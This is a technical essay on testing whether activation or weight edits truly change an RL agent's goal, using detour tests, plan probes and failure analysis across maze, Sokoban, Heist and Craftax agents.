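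One of those uses is competition between routes. If two short-range channels hold arrows in different directions on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both plans active. Short routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner; the network doesn't seem to measure route length.

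The last step turns the plan into a move. The agent-movement channels copy the box plan, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand, and add a route from the agent to the box. Four channels then pick out the move planned for the agent's current square, and four more spread that move across the grid. The final layers read the action from this second set of four.

The researchers found similar path channels and extension filters in four more networks of the same design, so the process isn't peculiar to one training run. Their account is still incomplete, because slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Adding a block in a detour test is a change of this kind, so an edited agent might change its route for reasons unrelated to its target. It would be wise to try several block shapes in each layout.

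### Why control of the next move is not a new goal

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how well they could control the agent by rewriting different channels. They took 10,000 moves from ordinary play and tried to make the agent choose a different move each time.

| Channels edited | Agent made the intended move |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next move, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
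| Box movement and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement only | 86.3% |
| Agent movement only | 53.2% |

The agent-movement channels scored low partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and those channels matter only when it isn't.

The edits near the top of the table are the most effective but the least like a change of goal. A next-move channel represents up, down, left or right and cannot specify a destination. Scores rise towards the end of the network because fewer later computations can override the edit. A researcher who chose an editing method by how reliably it changed the next move would therefore tend to pick one that acts after route-finding, which is too late to set a new target.

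The maze network may contain similar signals. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes a channel whose total activation indicates whether the cheese is above the mouse. In mazes like those used in training, the cheese was almost certainly above the mouse when the total exceeded 30, but the signal was less reliable in other mazes. Raising the total would presumably make the mouse more likely to go up. On the detour to N, this would help with the first two moves and hinder the last two.

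Near-perfect control of single moves can produce a successful detour even when the agent's own route-finding contributes nothing. A researcher could find a route, such as up two squares, right five and down two, and rewrite the next-move channels at every step to make the agent follow it. If each edit worked 99.7% of the time and failures were independent, the agent would complete all nine moves correctly in about 97% of runs.

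A detour test therefore needs a rule about what the edit may contain. The researcher should choose the edit before adding the block, or at least without using the block's position. The edit may specify N, and the researcher may reapply it at every step, but it shouldn't specify any squares on the way to N. By this rule, the Sokoban experiments in which Bush and colleagues sent the agent along a longer route don't test a new target, because the edits marked squares along the routes.

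### How editing a plan can damage route-finding

An agent needs its path channels to find a detour, so editing them can damage its route-finding. Taufeeque and colleagues found that erasing the contents of 37 path channels lowered the solve rate about four times as much as erasing those of the 37 other channels. An edit that overwrites many path channels could therefore make an agent fail regardless of which target the edit was meant to set.

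A much smaller edit could do harm that is harder to recognise. Suppose the maze network worked like the Sokoban network, and an edit held a strong "right" arrow on every square from S to N, including S and the blocked square. The positive value on the blocked square would stop the network from pruning the route, as happened when Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at a wall to be positive. The arrow on S would also suppress "up", the first move of the detour, so the mouse would walk to the block and stay there.

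The edit would have disabled route-finding only on the squares it touched, and the mouse might still navigate well elsewhere in the maze. But it would look as if the mouse had never tried to use its route-finding to reach N. A matched disruption control could miss the problem, since random values of the same strength probably wouldn't form a chain of arrows through a wall. A restoration edit that wrote "left" on every square from S to O would fail at the left-hand block for the same reason, which could make the damage seem more general than it is.

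It helps to repeat the test with the edit removed only from the blocked square and S. If the mouse then finds a way round to N, the edit was interfering with route-finding on those squares. If it goes to O, the arrows were probably the only thing directing it to N.

Some edits inside route-finding seem to do little harm. When Bush and colleagues added "never" vectors to the short route, the agent could usually still solve the level by the long one, probably because the vectors acted much like a wall, removing one route and leaving the network to complete another. An edit that forces a particular route, by contrast, has to override the network whenever that route is wrong.

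An edit can also fail simply because it is misaligned with the board. Each Sokoban channel is shifted relative to the board by up to two squares horizontally and vertically, and Taufeeque and colleagues had to estimate the shift for all 96. A researcher who overlooked this could write arrows on the wrong squares, or inside walls, and conclude that the network had ignored the edit.

### Reading the plan after an edit

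Researchers who can read an agent's plan can check directly whether an edit has affected its route-finding. The procedure below combines methods from the Sokoban work for use with a new target.

1. Learn to read the plan from the unedited agent, and record how often the reading is wrong.
2. Choose the edit with the corridor open, then add the block and leave the edit unchanged.
3. Read the plan after each of the first several moves, including any standing moves that the agent needs.
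4. Check whether the arrows form a connected route from the agent to N that avoids the block.
5. Compare this plan with the unedited agent's plan when the object it seeks is on N.

If the plan goes around the block to N and the agent follows it, the new target has reached the agent's route-finding. If the agent doesn't follow that plan, the problem lies in how the network turns plans into moves. A plan that runs through the block suggests that the edit is overriding the pruning of bad routes. A sound plan that leads to O suggests that the edit acts too late or is too weak, or that O is a rival goal. In a damaged network, the plan may not settle at all. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened their network's plan-maintaining weights too much, the plan got stuck in a loop, and activations outside the loop changed rapidly and randomly at every step.

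There is a trap in step 4, because an edit can change the reading without changing the plan. Bush and colleagues read plans with probes that give each square a score for each of five classes: up, down, left, right and never. The score for class k is

ℓₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 activations at that square and wₖ is the probe's vector for the class. Their edits add the same vector to the activations, which changes the score to

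wₖ · (g + wₖ) = wₖ · g + ‖wₖ‖²

The score for k has to rise whether or not the rest of the network responds, so an arrow on an edited square is very weak evidence of a new plan. Useful evidence has to come from squares the researcher didn't edit, preferably in a later layer or after another round of computation.

The Sokoban examples partly meet this standard. In one level, Bush and colleagues edited the squares of the short route and the first square of the long one. Four moves later, the plan they read from the network followed the long route, including squares they hadn't edited. Without the edit, the plan at the same point followed the short route. They give a similar example for a box, and more in an appendix. These examples don't establish a success rate, but they show the network completing a route from a small edit.

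They don't show a new goal, however, because the agent was still trying to push the same boxes onto marked squares. An edit to the target would have to make the network plan towards an unmarked square, which these experiments didn't attempt. It would also probably have to change more than the eight channels that mark targets, because the filters that start the backward chains detect targets in the picture itself. The real target could therefore keep producing arrows after the edit.

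Plans read from a network also contain errors unrelated to edits. Bush and colleagues found missing or wrong arrows in many plans, even in examples chosen because the plan was correct in at least one layer. Errors were more common in the agent's path than in the paths of boxes, and mainly involved moves where the agent wasn't pushing anything. Almost all disappeared later in the episode. A maze has no boxes, so a plan read there might consist entirely of the agent's path, which is the less reliable kind. One missing arrow shouldn't count as a failed plan, and the edited agent's error rate means little without the unedited agent's rate in the same layout.

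Taufeeque and colleagues argue that another weakness of probes is that they give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. When the researchers edited the agent's planned box movements, probe vectors produced the intended move 82.5% of the time and the path channels 86.3%. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 20.7% for probe vectors and 53.2% for the path channels. Reading the path channels directly therefore seems better when someone has identified them.

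Nobody seems to have found comparable path channels in the maze network, but a substitute is possible because the network has no memory. Mini and colleagues placed the mouse on every open square, recorded its action probabilities, and drew an arrow there. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of going right minus that of going left, and its vertical part is the probability of going up minus that of going down. In a blocked maze, a researcher could trace these arrows from S, and could also check squares that the mouse never reaches. If the arrows along the top corridor lead to N but those at S point into the block, the edited mouse could finish the detour if it started it. The arrows describe only behaviour, so they can't show whether the network computed a route or has a separate reaction on each square that happens to point the right way.

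### Locating the stages in other networks

Without a full account of a network, a researcher can look for the layer where information about the target declines and information about direction increases. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* did this for the agent that collects coloured keys in Heist, using probes trained on each layer to predict which object the agent was after and which way it should move. In the third convolutional layer, the probes were right about the object 99.3% of the time and about the direction 63.6% of the time. In the second fully connected layer, near the end of the network, they were right 76.8% and 67.3% of the time.

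The author concludes that the network first identifies its goal, then works out how to reach it. On this view, edits to the convolutional layers can redirect the agent because they change the goal before the network turns it into a direction. The fall in information about the object is clear, but the evidence for a separate navigation stage is weaker. Accuracy for direction rose by less than four percentage points from the first of those two layers to the second, and fell to 51.7% in a layer between them.

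The depth of the edit made a large difference. Adding a constant to the fourth convolutional layer sent the agent to the red key first in at most 52% of runs, but the same kind of edit to the second layer reached 75%. For the gem, which normally comes after all the keys, the best results were 3% in the fourth layer, 12% in the second and 50% in the first. The author suggests that early edits bypass the order the agent learned in training, but also argues that editing too early should interfere with the network's representation of its surroundings. That is hard to reconcile with the first layer being the best place to select the gem. None of these edits were tested with a blocked route.

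A detour test would be more informative if a researcher repeated it at every layer. A reader of the original maze work suggested something similar for the cheese vector. Subtracting the cheese from the input picture removes it, so the network may begin to plan at the layer where subtraction stops having this effect. The corresponding sign for a new target would be that edits at every layer bring the mouse to N by the open corridor, but only edits at earlier layers bring it there by the detour. The researcher would have to make the edits equally disruptive at each layer, since otherwise a late edit might fail just because it was stronger.

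### The Craftax agent

Bush then looked for an editable goal in the Craftax agent, partly inspired by Wentworth's proposal. Craftax seemed a good place to look because its many tasks draw on the same skills, such as fighting and navigating. An agent with general route-finding could plausibly apply it to whichever task it was pursuing. The agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it receives a record of its past observations as well as the current one.

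In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, Bush first tried to edit the agent's activations. He trained probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's observation. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

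Bush concludes from the first result that the agent doesn't represent these goals explicitly, which seems too strong. If the scene and the agent's inventory usually make the next task obvious, as the post says they do, a probe on the observation will already do well, leaving a probe on the activations little room to do better even if the agent does represent its goal. The failed edits are more direct evidence, though they show only that these vectors didn't work. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, the activations predicted the plan far better than the observation did, and adding the probes' vectors changed the route.

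Editing the weights worked much better. Transplanting 0.01% to 1% of them from a retrained copy was enough to match that copy. Bush trained each copy for another 50 million steps on one of 12 rewards, with a penalty that kept most weights close to their original values. The rewards were for tasks such as hunting a particular animal or monster, making torches, mining iron and placing stone on water. He scored each edited agent by its average reward over 1,000 episodes.

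The transplanted weights seem to be tied to particular tasks. When Bush repeated the training for one reward with five different random seeds, the weights that changed most were often the same, whereas weights picked at random would have had almost no overlap. Training the agent to hunt zombies also changed many of the same weights as training it to hunt skeletons, which takes similar skills. When he transplanted the weights for two tasks together, the agent mostly pursued both.

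Bush thinks the agent has retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning. Training the agent to gather coal, for example, may just strengthen existing tendencies that become active when coal is nearby. The agent would then have many sets of weights, each tied to a task it already knew, and no single place where a researcher could write in an arbitrary target. Two transplants can work together, which is consistent with this view because a single slot for the current target would probably have held only one of them. This evidence isn't decisive, since an agent could also plan for two tasks in turn.

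He calls the evidence inconclusive because the transplanted weights could plausibly evaluate how attractive actions are for different goals. If they do, changing them would come closer to changing what the agent pursues. We can't use the reward totals to decide between these readings, because an agent that just walks towards any cow it sees would collect plenty of reward on open ground.

Tasks with several steps have a similar weakness as evidence of planning. An agent needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron, so it has to complete other steps first. But the original agent had already been rewarded for many of those steps, and they could have persisted as habits. *Searching for Goals*, the version of the study on Bush's site, describes another edited agent as building bridges across water. That agent was rewarded only for placing stone on water, and an agent that did this wherever it could would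 sometimes build a bridge even if it had no goal of reaching the other side.

A detour would be a more direct test. A researcher could put cows behind a lake, or behind a wall with a gap at the far end, and compare the edited agent with the retrained copy and with the original agent on a task it already pursued. If the edited agent stopped at the water's edge while the original could walk round to reach its usual target, that would support the reflex reading. The retrained copy matters because if it also stopped at the edge, the transplant would have copied a reflex faithfully.

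### Whether the maze edit changes a goal or a belief

A successful detour would not show what the edit had changed. The cheese-tracking channels in the maze network mostly carry the cheese's location, so setting an activation at N to +5.5 may just make the network represent cheese there. The mouse's goal would still be cheese, but it would be wrong about where the cheese is. Readers raised this objection when the maze results first appeared, and it applies to any edit that works by imitating an object.

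The researchers replied that "motivation" in such a network can only be shorthand for some part of its computation. Here it means the part that attracts the mouse to a place and tracks the cheese when there is any, so changing where that part attracts the mouse is one way to change its motivation. They added that different cheese-tracking channels seem to trigger slightly different kinds of cheese-seeking, which is a little more than one would expect from a simple record of where the cheese is.

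Even if one accepts this, the objection still has some practical force. Editing a belief can only produce behaviour that the agent's existing goals would produce if the belief were true. A false belief that there is cheese at N can bring a mouse there, but it is hard to see what false belief would reliably make a more sophisticated agent sort red balls into a blue basket. The researchers agreed that editing beliefs probably wouldn't give that kind of control.

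The model from the start of this section shows why a detour can't settle the matter. Suppose that the target passed to route-finding depends on both what the agent wants and where it believes that thing to be. One edit leaves the mouse wanting cheese and changes its belief about the location to N. Another makes it want to be at N, whatever is there. In both cases g = N, so the network computes the same ρ(N, m) in the open maze and the same ρ(N, m′) after the block goes in. The two explanations give a successful detour the same probability:

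P(detour | changed goal) / P(detour | changed belief) = 1

By Bayes' rule, someone who considered the two equally likely beforehand should still consider them equally likely after a hundred successful detours. The successes would, however, be strong evidence against the hypothesis that the edit acts only on the next move.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by switching off the edit when the agent reaches N and finds nothing there. An agent that mistakenly believed the cheese was at N should resume looking for it, while one that had acquired a lasting goal of being at N should stay. This test requires an agent with memory, or an edit to its weights. In the maze network, an activation edit reintroduces the false signal at every step while it is on, and the network returns to its original behaviour as soon as the edit stops.

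The distinction may not exist inside some networks. In the Sokoban network, a marked square produces positive values in the path channels and a wall produces negative ones. Taufeeque and colleagues think these values work partly as a plan and partly as an estimate of how worthwhile each move is. Writing a positive value on an empty square might therefore mean both "there is a target here" and "it is good to push a box here", with no fact about which of the two the edit changed.

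Heist is a better setting for the question because it has several objects that the agent might pursue, so an edit could select an object or a place. In *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, zeroing activations in one region made the agent avoid that region whichever object was there, so that edit concerned a place. Adding a constant to a whole layer specifies no place, yet at the right strength it nearly always sent the agent to the green key, which looks more like a change in the agent's goal. However, the post describes varying each object's position within its own arm of a four-armed maze, so the constant may have selected the arm and not the key. Moving the green key to another arm while keeping the constant fixed would test this. If the agent followed the key to its new arm, even when a block forced it to take a longer route, neither a preference for one arm nor a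 false belief about the key's location would explain this well.

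## What the failed route and the agent's internal map show

A count of arrivals does not distinguish between failed runs. *ScoutNav* (2026), which describes an agent that follows written directions through buildings, includes two runs that failed in different ways. In one, the agent followed the correct route closely but entered the bedroom next door and stopped 3.74 metres from its goal. In the other, it reversed its heading four times in a row, walked 61.6 metres on a 13.9-metre route and stopped 3.19 metres away. Both runs failed because success meant stopping within 3 metres, but a score based on final distance would rank the second one higher.

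An edited mouse's failures can differ just as much, and its route costs almost nothing to record.

### Four kinds of failed route

Shallow retargeting should leave the mouse pressed against the block, but a mouse whose network doesn't register the block would end up there too. *LG-VLN* (2026) describes a common navigation failure in which the system wrongly classes an obstacle as passable and repeatedly tries to cross it. An edit could cause that error by damaging the network's representation of walls. The mouse may also have been somewhat drawn to N before the edit, since Mini and colleagues found that the unedited mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line.

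If the mouse walks to O instead, a rival goal is the obvious explanation, but a weak edit could also cause this. The walk is also poor evidence of whether the edit damaged navigation. The left-hand corridor is straight and open, so a mouse that could no longer take detours might still reach O.

Undamaged agents also wander and oscillate, so these behaviours suggest capability damage but don't prove it. In *VLN-MME* (2025), agents built on multimodal language models looped in 106 of 148 failed runs, but also in 42 of 52 successful ones, where the looping was usually near the target. When Arghal and colleagues hid part of the grid from an unedited language model, it backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same except for walking into walls. A mouse may also oscillate because two targets attract it about equally.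 Without a memory, it chooses between them afresh at every step.

A mouse may also be on a sensible route to N when the run ends. The edit may then have worked, and the move limit is the first thing to check. But mild damage could have slowed the mouse, and in the small maze a mouse heading for the top-right corner would follow most of the same route.

### Measuring a route

Two kinds of progress help to separate these cases. Let d be the straight-line distance to N and ℓ the number of moves on the shortest open route to N, with subscript 0 for the start of the run and T for the end. Then

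straight-line progress = (d₀ − d_T) / d₀

path progress = (ℓ₀ − ℓ_T) / ℓ₀

A third measure is the share of moves that lie on a shortest route to a given target. The researcher should calculate this for N, for O and for any suspected rival target, such as the top-right corner. The fourth is the number of wall collisions, which are moves that leave the mouse in place.

Suppose a mouse has 13 moves. It walks to the block, bumps into it once, turns back and takes the detour.

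| Moves | Straight-line distance to N | Shortest route to N | Shortest route to O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 9 | 5 |
| 1–2: right, right | 3.0 | 11 | 7 |
| 3: right, into the block | 3.0 | 11 | 7 |
| 4–5: left, left | 5.0 | 9 | 5 |
| 6–7: up, up | 5.4 | 7 | 7 |
| 8–12: right five times | 2.0 | 2 | 12 |
| 13: down | 1.0 | 1 | 13 |

After two moves, the mouse is 40% closer to N in a straight line, but its remaining route is 22% longer. After seven moves, it is 8% further away in a straight line, but its remaining route is 22% shorter. It runs out of moves one square short of N.

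Ten of the 13 moves were optimal for N and two were optimal for O, because turning back from the block is the right move for both. Nine were optimal for the top-right corner. Only the last move down distinguishes a mouse heading for N from one heading for the corner, so the researcher would need the mirrored maze to tell them apart.

The next table compares this run with three others that would get the same pass-or-fail score. The mouse that walks to O stops there after five moves, and the others use all 13.

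| Run | Straight-line progress | Path progress | Optimal for N | Optimal for O | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses against the block | 40% | −22% | 0% | 0% | 11 |
| Walks to O | −100% | −56% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Alternates right and left from S | 20% | −11% | 46% | 46% | 0 |
| Takes the detour late | 80% | 89% | 77% | 15% | 1 |

The oscillating mouse makes optimal moves nearly half the time because every second move undoes a mistake. A researcher who looked only at the share of optimal moves might conclude that the mouse was partly heading for N. Counting reversals avoids this error. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) detects such patterns automatically, including shuttling between a few squares, retracing a path, alternating single steps and standing idle.

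Measures designed for predicting failure in general can be misleading when the correct route is a detour. Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *GroundControl*, score the efficiency of a run as

|d₀ − d_T| / Σ|d_{t+1} − d_t|

where d is again the straight-line distance. A mouse that takes the nine-move detour perfectly scores 0.87, because its first two moves take it further from N. The mouse that presses against the block scores a perfect 1. Their other measures, such as net progress, would still count against the second mouse. Replacing d with ℓ would give the perfect detour a score of 1, but the pressing mouse would keep its 1 as well unless the researcher also removed the absolute value from the numerator, which would change its score to −1.

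### How an unedited language model navigates

These measures need an unedited agent for comparison, because agents make many mistakes in ordinary navigation too. In the most thorough recent example, Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, the OpenAI model from the study of single moves described earlier. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. They generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, where a density of 0 means no inner walls and 1 means a maze without loops.

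| Grid size | Optimal moves | Wall density | Optimal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 0 | 100.0% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1.0 | 66.6% |

In mazes without loops, a third of the unedited model's moves were wrong, so an edited agent with the same error rate there would show no sign of damage.

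Reflecting, rotating or otherwise transforming the grids, as described earlier, made no clear difference to success or accuracy (p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.95 across 300 pairs), so a fixed pull towards one side of the grid is unlikely in this model. The same test would be useful after an edit, because an edit that really specified "right" would produce good routes in some orientations and bad ones in others.

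Objects that resemble goals affected the model. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. But fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the model took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, a gap too small to mean much with about 100 runs of each. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A stray object in a detour test could therefore draw an agent off its route regardless of the edit.

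### Decoding the agent's map

A move can be wrong in the real grid but right according to the agent's internal representation of it. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe. The probe took activations recorded just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of one square, and classified that square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. Applying the probe to every square produced a map.

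The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, but its maps were blurred. Arghal and colleagues' conference poster reports that on 15×15 grids, the probe labelled the true goal square as a goal 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares it labelled as goals were correct. This implies that it marked about a dozen squares as goals for every real one. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was correct about 80% of the time on 7×7 grids and between 20% and 40% of the time on 15×15 grids, though the average error stayed below two squares.

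Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the shortest route on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the map. The share was 88.4% at a wall density of 0.2 but 37.4% in mazes without loops. They conclude that many apparent failures reflect inaccurate internal maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That is plausible, but 57.9% probably overstates how many errors the maps explain. There are only four possible moves, and often two of them are optimal, so some mistakes would look sensible even on a map of the wrong grid. The model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded maps (86.9% were optimal in the real grid and 82.5% on the maps). When a move was wrong on the map, it was usually right in the real grid (86.6% of the time on 7×7 grids and 61.1% on 15×15). In those cases, the decoded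 map was more likely to be wrong than the model's own representation.

More of the moves looked optimal when several possible positions were allowed for the agent and goal. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model plans under uncertainty about where things are. That may be true, but any move is also more likely to be optimal for at least one position when the set of positions is larger. Decoding maps from unrelated grids and scoring the same moves against them would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

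### Comparing maps before and after an edit

These navigation and map results all come from an unedited agent. To apply the method to a failed detour, a researcher would train the probe on the unedited network, then use it without retraining to decode maps of the same blocked maze before and after the edit.

Suppose the edited mouse presses against the block in every run, so none of its 13 moves is optimal for N in the real maze. If the decoded map has an open corridor where the block should be, all 13 are optimal on the map, and the edit has probably damaged the network's representation of walls. If the map contains the block and puts the target at N, the network has the information it needs for the detour but isn't using it properly. If the map contains the block but still puts the target at O, the edit probably acts too late to change the target, as in shallow retargeting.

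A single map is weak evidence for any of these. In the language model, the probe missed 17% to 33% of real wall squares, depending on grid size, so a block missing from the map will often be the probe's mistake. The researcher should compare how often the block is missing across many runs with and without the edit.

The probe may also fail because the edited activations are unlike its training data. The map would then look scrambled even if later layers could still use the information. Matched disruption controls would help distinguish this from damage. If these equally disruptive edits scramble the map but the mouse can still take detours, a scrambled map is not evidence of damage. A target that appears at N is also weak evidence when the probe reads the same activations that the edit changed, the same problem described earlier for Sokoban plans.

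Decoding a map from some activations doesn't mean that editing them will change the agent's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues copied activations from grids in which the agent or goal was somewhere else, so that a different move was optimal. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 runs, including those that used the places where the probe could read the map. Copying all the layers at once did change it. For an agent like this, a researcher could easily choose an edit that altered the decoded map but not the route.

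### Finding the first decisive mistake

Another approach is to correct one error and see whether the rest of the run succeeds. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that follow written directions. The method compares the agent's perception, memory, planning and decisions at each step with the correct output. For each error, it substitutes the correct output and reruns the rest of the route. If the run now succeeds, that error was enough to cause the failure. If several errors meet this condition, the method attributes the failure to the earliest.

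In tests on three agents, correcting the ability blamed for a failure repaired between 81.3% and 96.7% of failed runs, with the highest rates for decisions and the lowest for memory. The method counts an error as the cause only if correcting it rescues the run, so differences between reruns may explain why the rates are not closer to 100%. The rule also works poorly on runs with two independent errors, because correcting either one alone may not rescue the run.

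This kind of attribution uses more than the visible shape of the route, which can mislead. Chen and colleagues class looping as a planning failure, but *VLN-MME* traces most loops to poor understanding of the scene, such as failing to recognise a room.

The maze network has no separate outputs for perception or planning, but a researcher can correct its moves. If an edited mouse always tries to go right and the researcher changes its first move to "up", it will push against the wall on its right until a second correction takes it to the top corridor. It will then walk the five squares to the corner unaided and need two more corrections to get down to N. That makes four corrections in nine moves, all where the route doesn't go right, which would fit a shallow edit very well. A damaged mouse should need corrections in less predictable places, including the straight corridor.

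Giving an agent the whole route can show whether it has trouble finding a path or following one. In Shindo and colleagues' grid world, GPT-OSS-120B completed about half of its tasks without help and all of them when a path-finding program suggested each move, so most of its trouble was in planning. The other models improved too, but they still failed some tasks, and most took routes more than twice as long as necessary, so they also had trouble following good advice.

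### Attraction to places that resemble the goal

A run can end in the wrong place because the network represents that place as similar to its goal. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that learns to reach a goal without receiving rewards. It learns a list of numbers ψ(s) for every state s, and the researchers show that, under an assumption about how training works, it acts to maximise

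Σ γᵗ ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g)

Here g is the goal, the product ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g) is high when the agent represents its current state as similar to the goal, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later states less weight.

The researchers moved the agent's starting point close to the goal at several stages of training. The agent went to the nearest region it represented as goal-like, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. They also gave a patch of a four-room maze the same numbers as the goal. The agent visited that room much more, and often went out of its way to the patch even in runs where it reached the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite numbers, the agent avoided it and found other routes to the goal.

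The last result is encouraging for detour tests because the researchers changed a representation and the agent adjusted its whole route. But the agent's goal stayed the same, and the change was in place during and after training, so the agent had time to adapt. The maze network also learned from rewards in the ordinary way and may not compare places in this way. It is still worth checking whether an edited mouse's failed runs tend to end on squares where its activations resemble those near cheese, because such a mouse could look lost while consistently following a misleading signal.

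### How a rival goal takes over

Earlier training can determine what competes with an edited agent's new target. Brown and Young trained an agent on two goals in turn. When the goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's attraction to that feature and left the new feature with less influence than it would otherwise have had. An agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring might therefore learn less about rings than expected and pass a black ring on its way to a red cross. A weight edit made by further training could have the same weakness if the new target resembles the old one.

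The Heist agent, which collects coloured keys in a fixed order, shows how one target could displace another inside a network. In that study, average activations tracked over whole runs showed that the same channels respond to every target, but at different levels. Strongly negative values mark the regions that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each key. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a run to −0.8 at the end.

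This could explain why adding a constant to a whole layer sends the agent to the green key. Higher activations are typical of a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. On this account, the edit switches the agent to another of its existing targets rather than creating a new one. An edit meant to specify N might accidentally do the same if it raised activations across the layer, and the agent would then navigate competently to the wrong target.

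The explanation is incomplete because the author can't say why lowering the activations favours the red key. Most of the successful edits to single positions used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so the targets may compete differently in ordinary play. The maze network has channels devoted to cheese, so its cheese and corner goals may not compete through shared levels.

The route can show when a rival goal took over. Suppose an edited mouse walks right to the block, bumps into it once and then walks left all the way to O. None of its first three moves is optimal for O, but all of the last seven are. The edit controlled the mouse until the block stopped it, so a rival that dominated from the start is unlikely. The count for the whole run, seven optimal moves out of ten, suggests a rival goal but doesn't show when it took over. A mouse that turned left at S would also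 end at O, but all of its moves would be optimal for O.

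## Combining the tests and estimating each cause

A researcher can estimate how much each cause contributes to an edited agent's failures by testing the agent repeatedly on the same mazes and changing one thing at a time. The design below is an example with invented success rates.

### Four conditions on the same 200 layouts

Suppose a researcher has 200 layouts, each with a start square, a new target N and a square O where the cheese would normally be. Every layout has an open version, where the mouse can walk directly to N, and a blocked version, where it must take a detour. The mouse runs once in each version under each of four conditions, and a run succeeds if the mouse reaches N.

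| Condition | Direct route to N | Detour to N |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited mouse, cheese on N | 96% | 88% |
| Edited mouse, cheese on N | 95% | 84% |
| Edited mouse, no cheese | 90% | 60% |
| Edited mouse, cheese on O | 82% | 30% |

The top row is the moved-object baseline. Adding the edit lowers detour success by 4 points. The cheese is still on N, where unedited circuits can detect it, so the mouse could reach it even if the edit set no target. This loss is therefore mainly evidence of capability damage.

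Removing the cheese causes a further drop of 24 points. The edit now has to set the target by itself, so this drop suggests an incomplete goal signal, which could come from a weak edit or a shallow one. Putting the cheese on O gives the mouse a rival goal and causes another 30-point drop. The three drops add up to the 58-point fall from 88% to 30%.

The direct routes show how much of each loss is specific to detours.

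| Change | Suspected cause | Loss on direct routes | Loss on detours | Extra loss on detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the edit | Capability damage | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Take the cheese off N | Incomplete goal signal | 5 | 24 | 19 |
| Put the cheese on O | Rival goal | 8 | 30 | 22 |
| All three | | 14 | 58 | 44 |

With no cheese in the maze, the edit still brings the mouse to N on 90% of the direct routes, so it is strong enough to set the mouse's direction. This suggests that shallow retargeting, rather than a weak edit, accounts for most of the 24 points, though the argument is weakened because the two kinds of route differ in difficulty, as explained below.

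The 4 points are a net effect, so they could understate the damage. Mini and colleagues' unedited mouse ignored its cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes they analysed, which leaves room for an edit that makes N more attractive to add 6 points while damage removes 10. A matched disruption control adds no attraction, so it should reveal the 10-point loss if the damage is general.

Some of the 24 points may come from a rival goal, because the top-right corner attracts the mouse in every condition and has less competition once the cheese is gone. The researcher should therefore count how many of the additional failures end in the corner and how many at the block.

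A similar count would help explain the 30 points. Putting the cheese on O raises failed detours from 80 to 140. If runs ending on O also rise by about 60, the rival goal explains the loss. If they rise by only 20, the cheese on O must also be interfering in some other way, perhaps through a conflict between the edited and unedited channels.

### The same failure with a different cause

Now suppose the edited mouse completes only 35% of the detours to cheese on N. A mouse that often fails to get round the block to real cheese is unlikely to do much better without it, so the later rates shouldn't be much above 35%. The detour rates might then be 88%, 35%, 32% and 30%.

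The total loss is still 58 points, but 53 of them now appear as soon as the researcher adds the edit. Removing the cheese lowers success by another 3 points, and putting it on O lowers it by 2 more. Someone who tested the edited mouse only with cheese on O would see a 30% success rate in both examples and couldn't tell that the main cause had changed from a faulty target to damage.

A mouse that succeeds in only 35% of runs has few successes left to lose, so the small later losses don't show that the edit sets the target well or that the rival is weak. To measure the other causes, the researcher would need a weaker edit that leaves the mouse able to reach the cheese.

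Direct-route success with cheese on N could still be 95% in this example. Then either the edit would have harmed something the mouse needs mainly for detours, or it would be holding the mouse against the block while leaving its route-finding intact. The routes of the failed runs should help show which happened.

### How precise the estimates are

In the first example, the estimate of damage rests on a difference between 88% and 84%. If the researcher treats these as results from separate sets of 200 mazes, the standard error is

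√[(0.88 × 0.12 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 200] ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −2.8 to 10.8 points. The data are compatible with no damage and with damage more than twice as large as the estimate.

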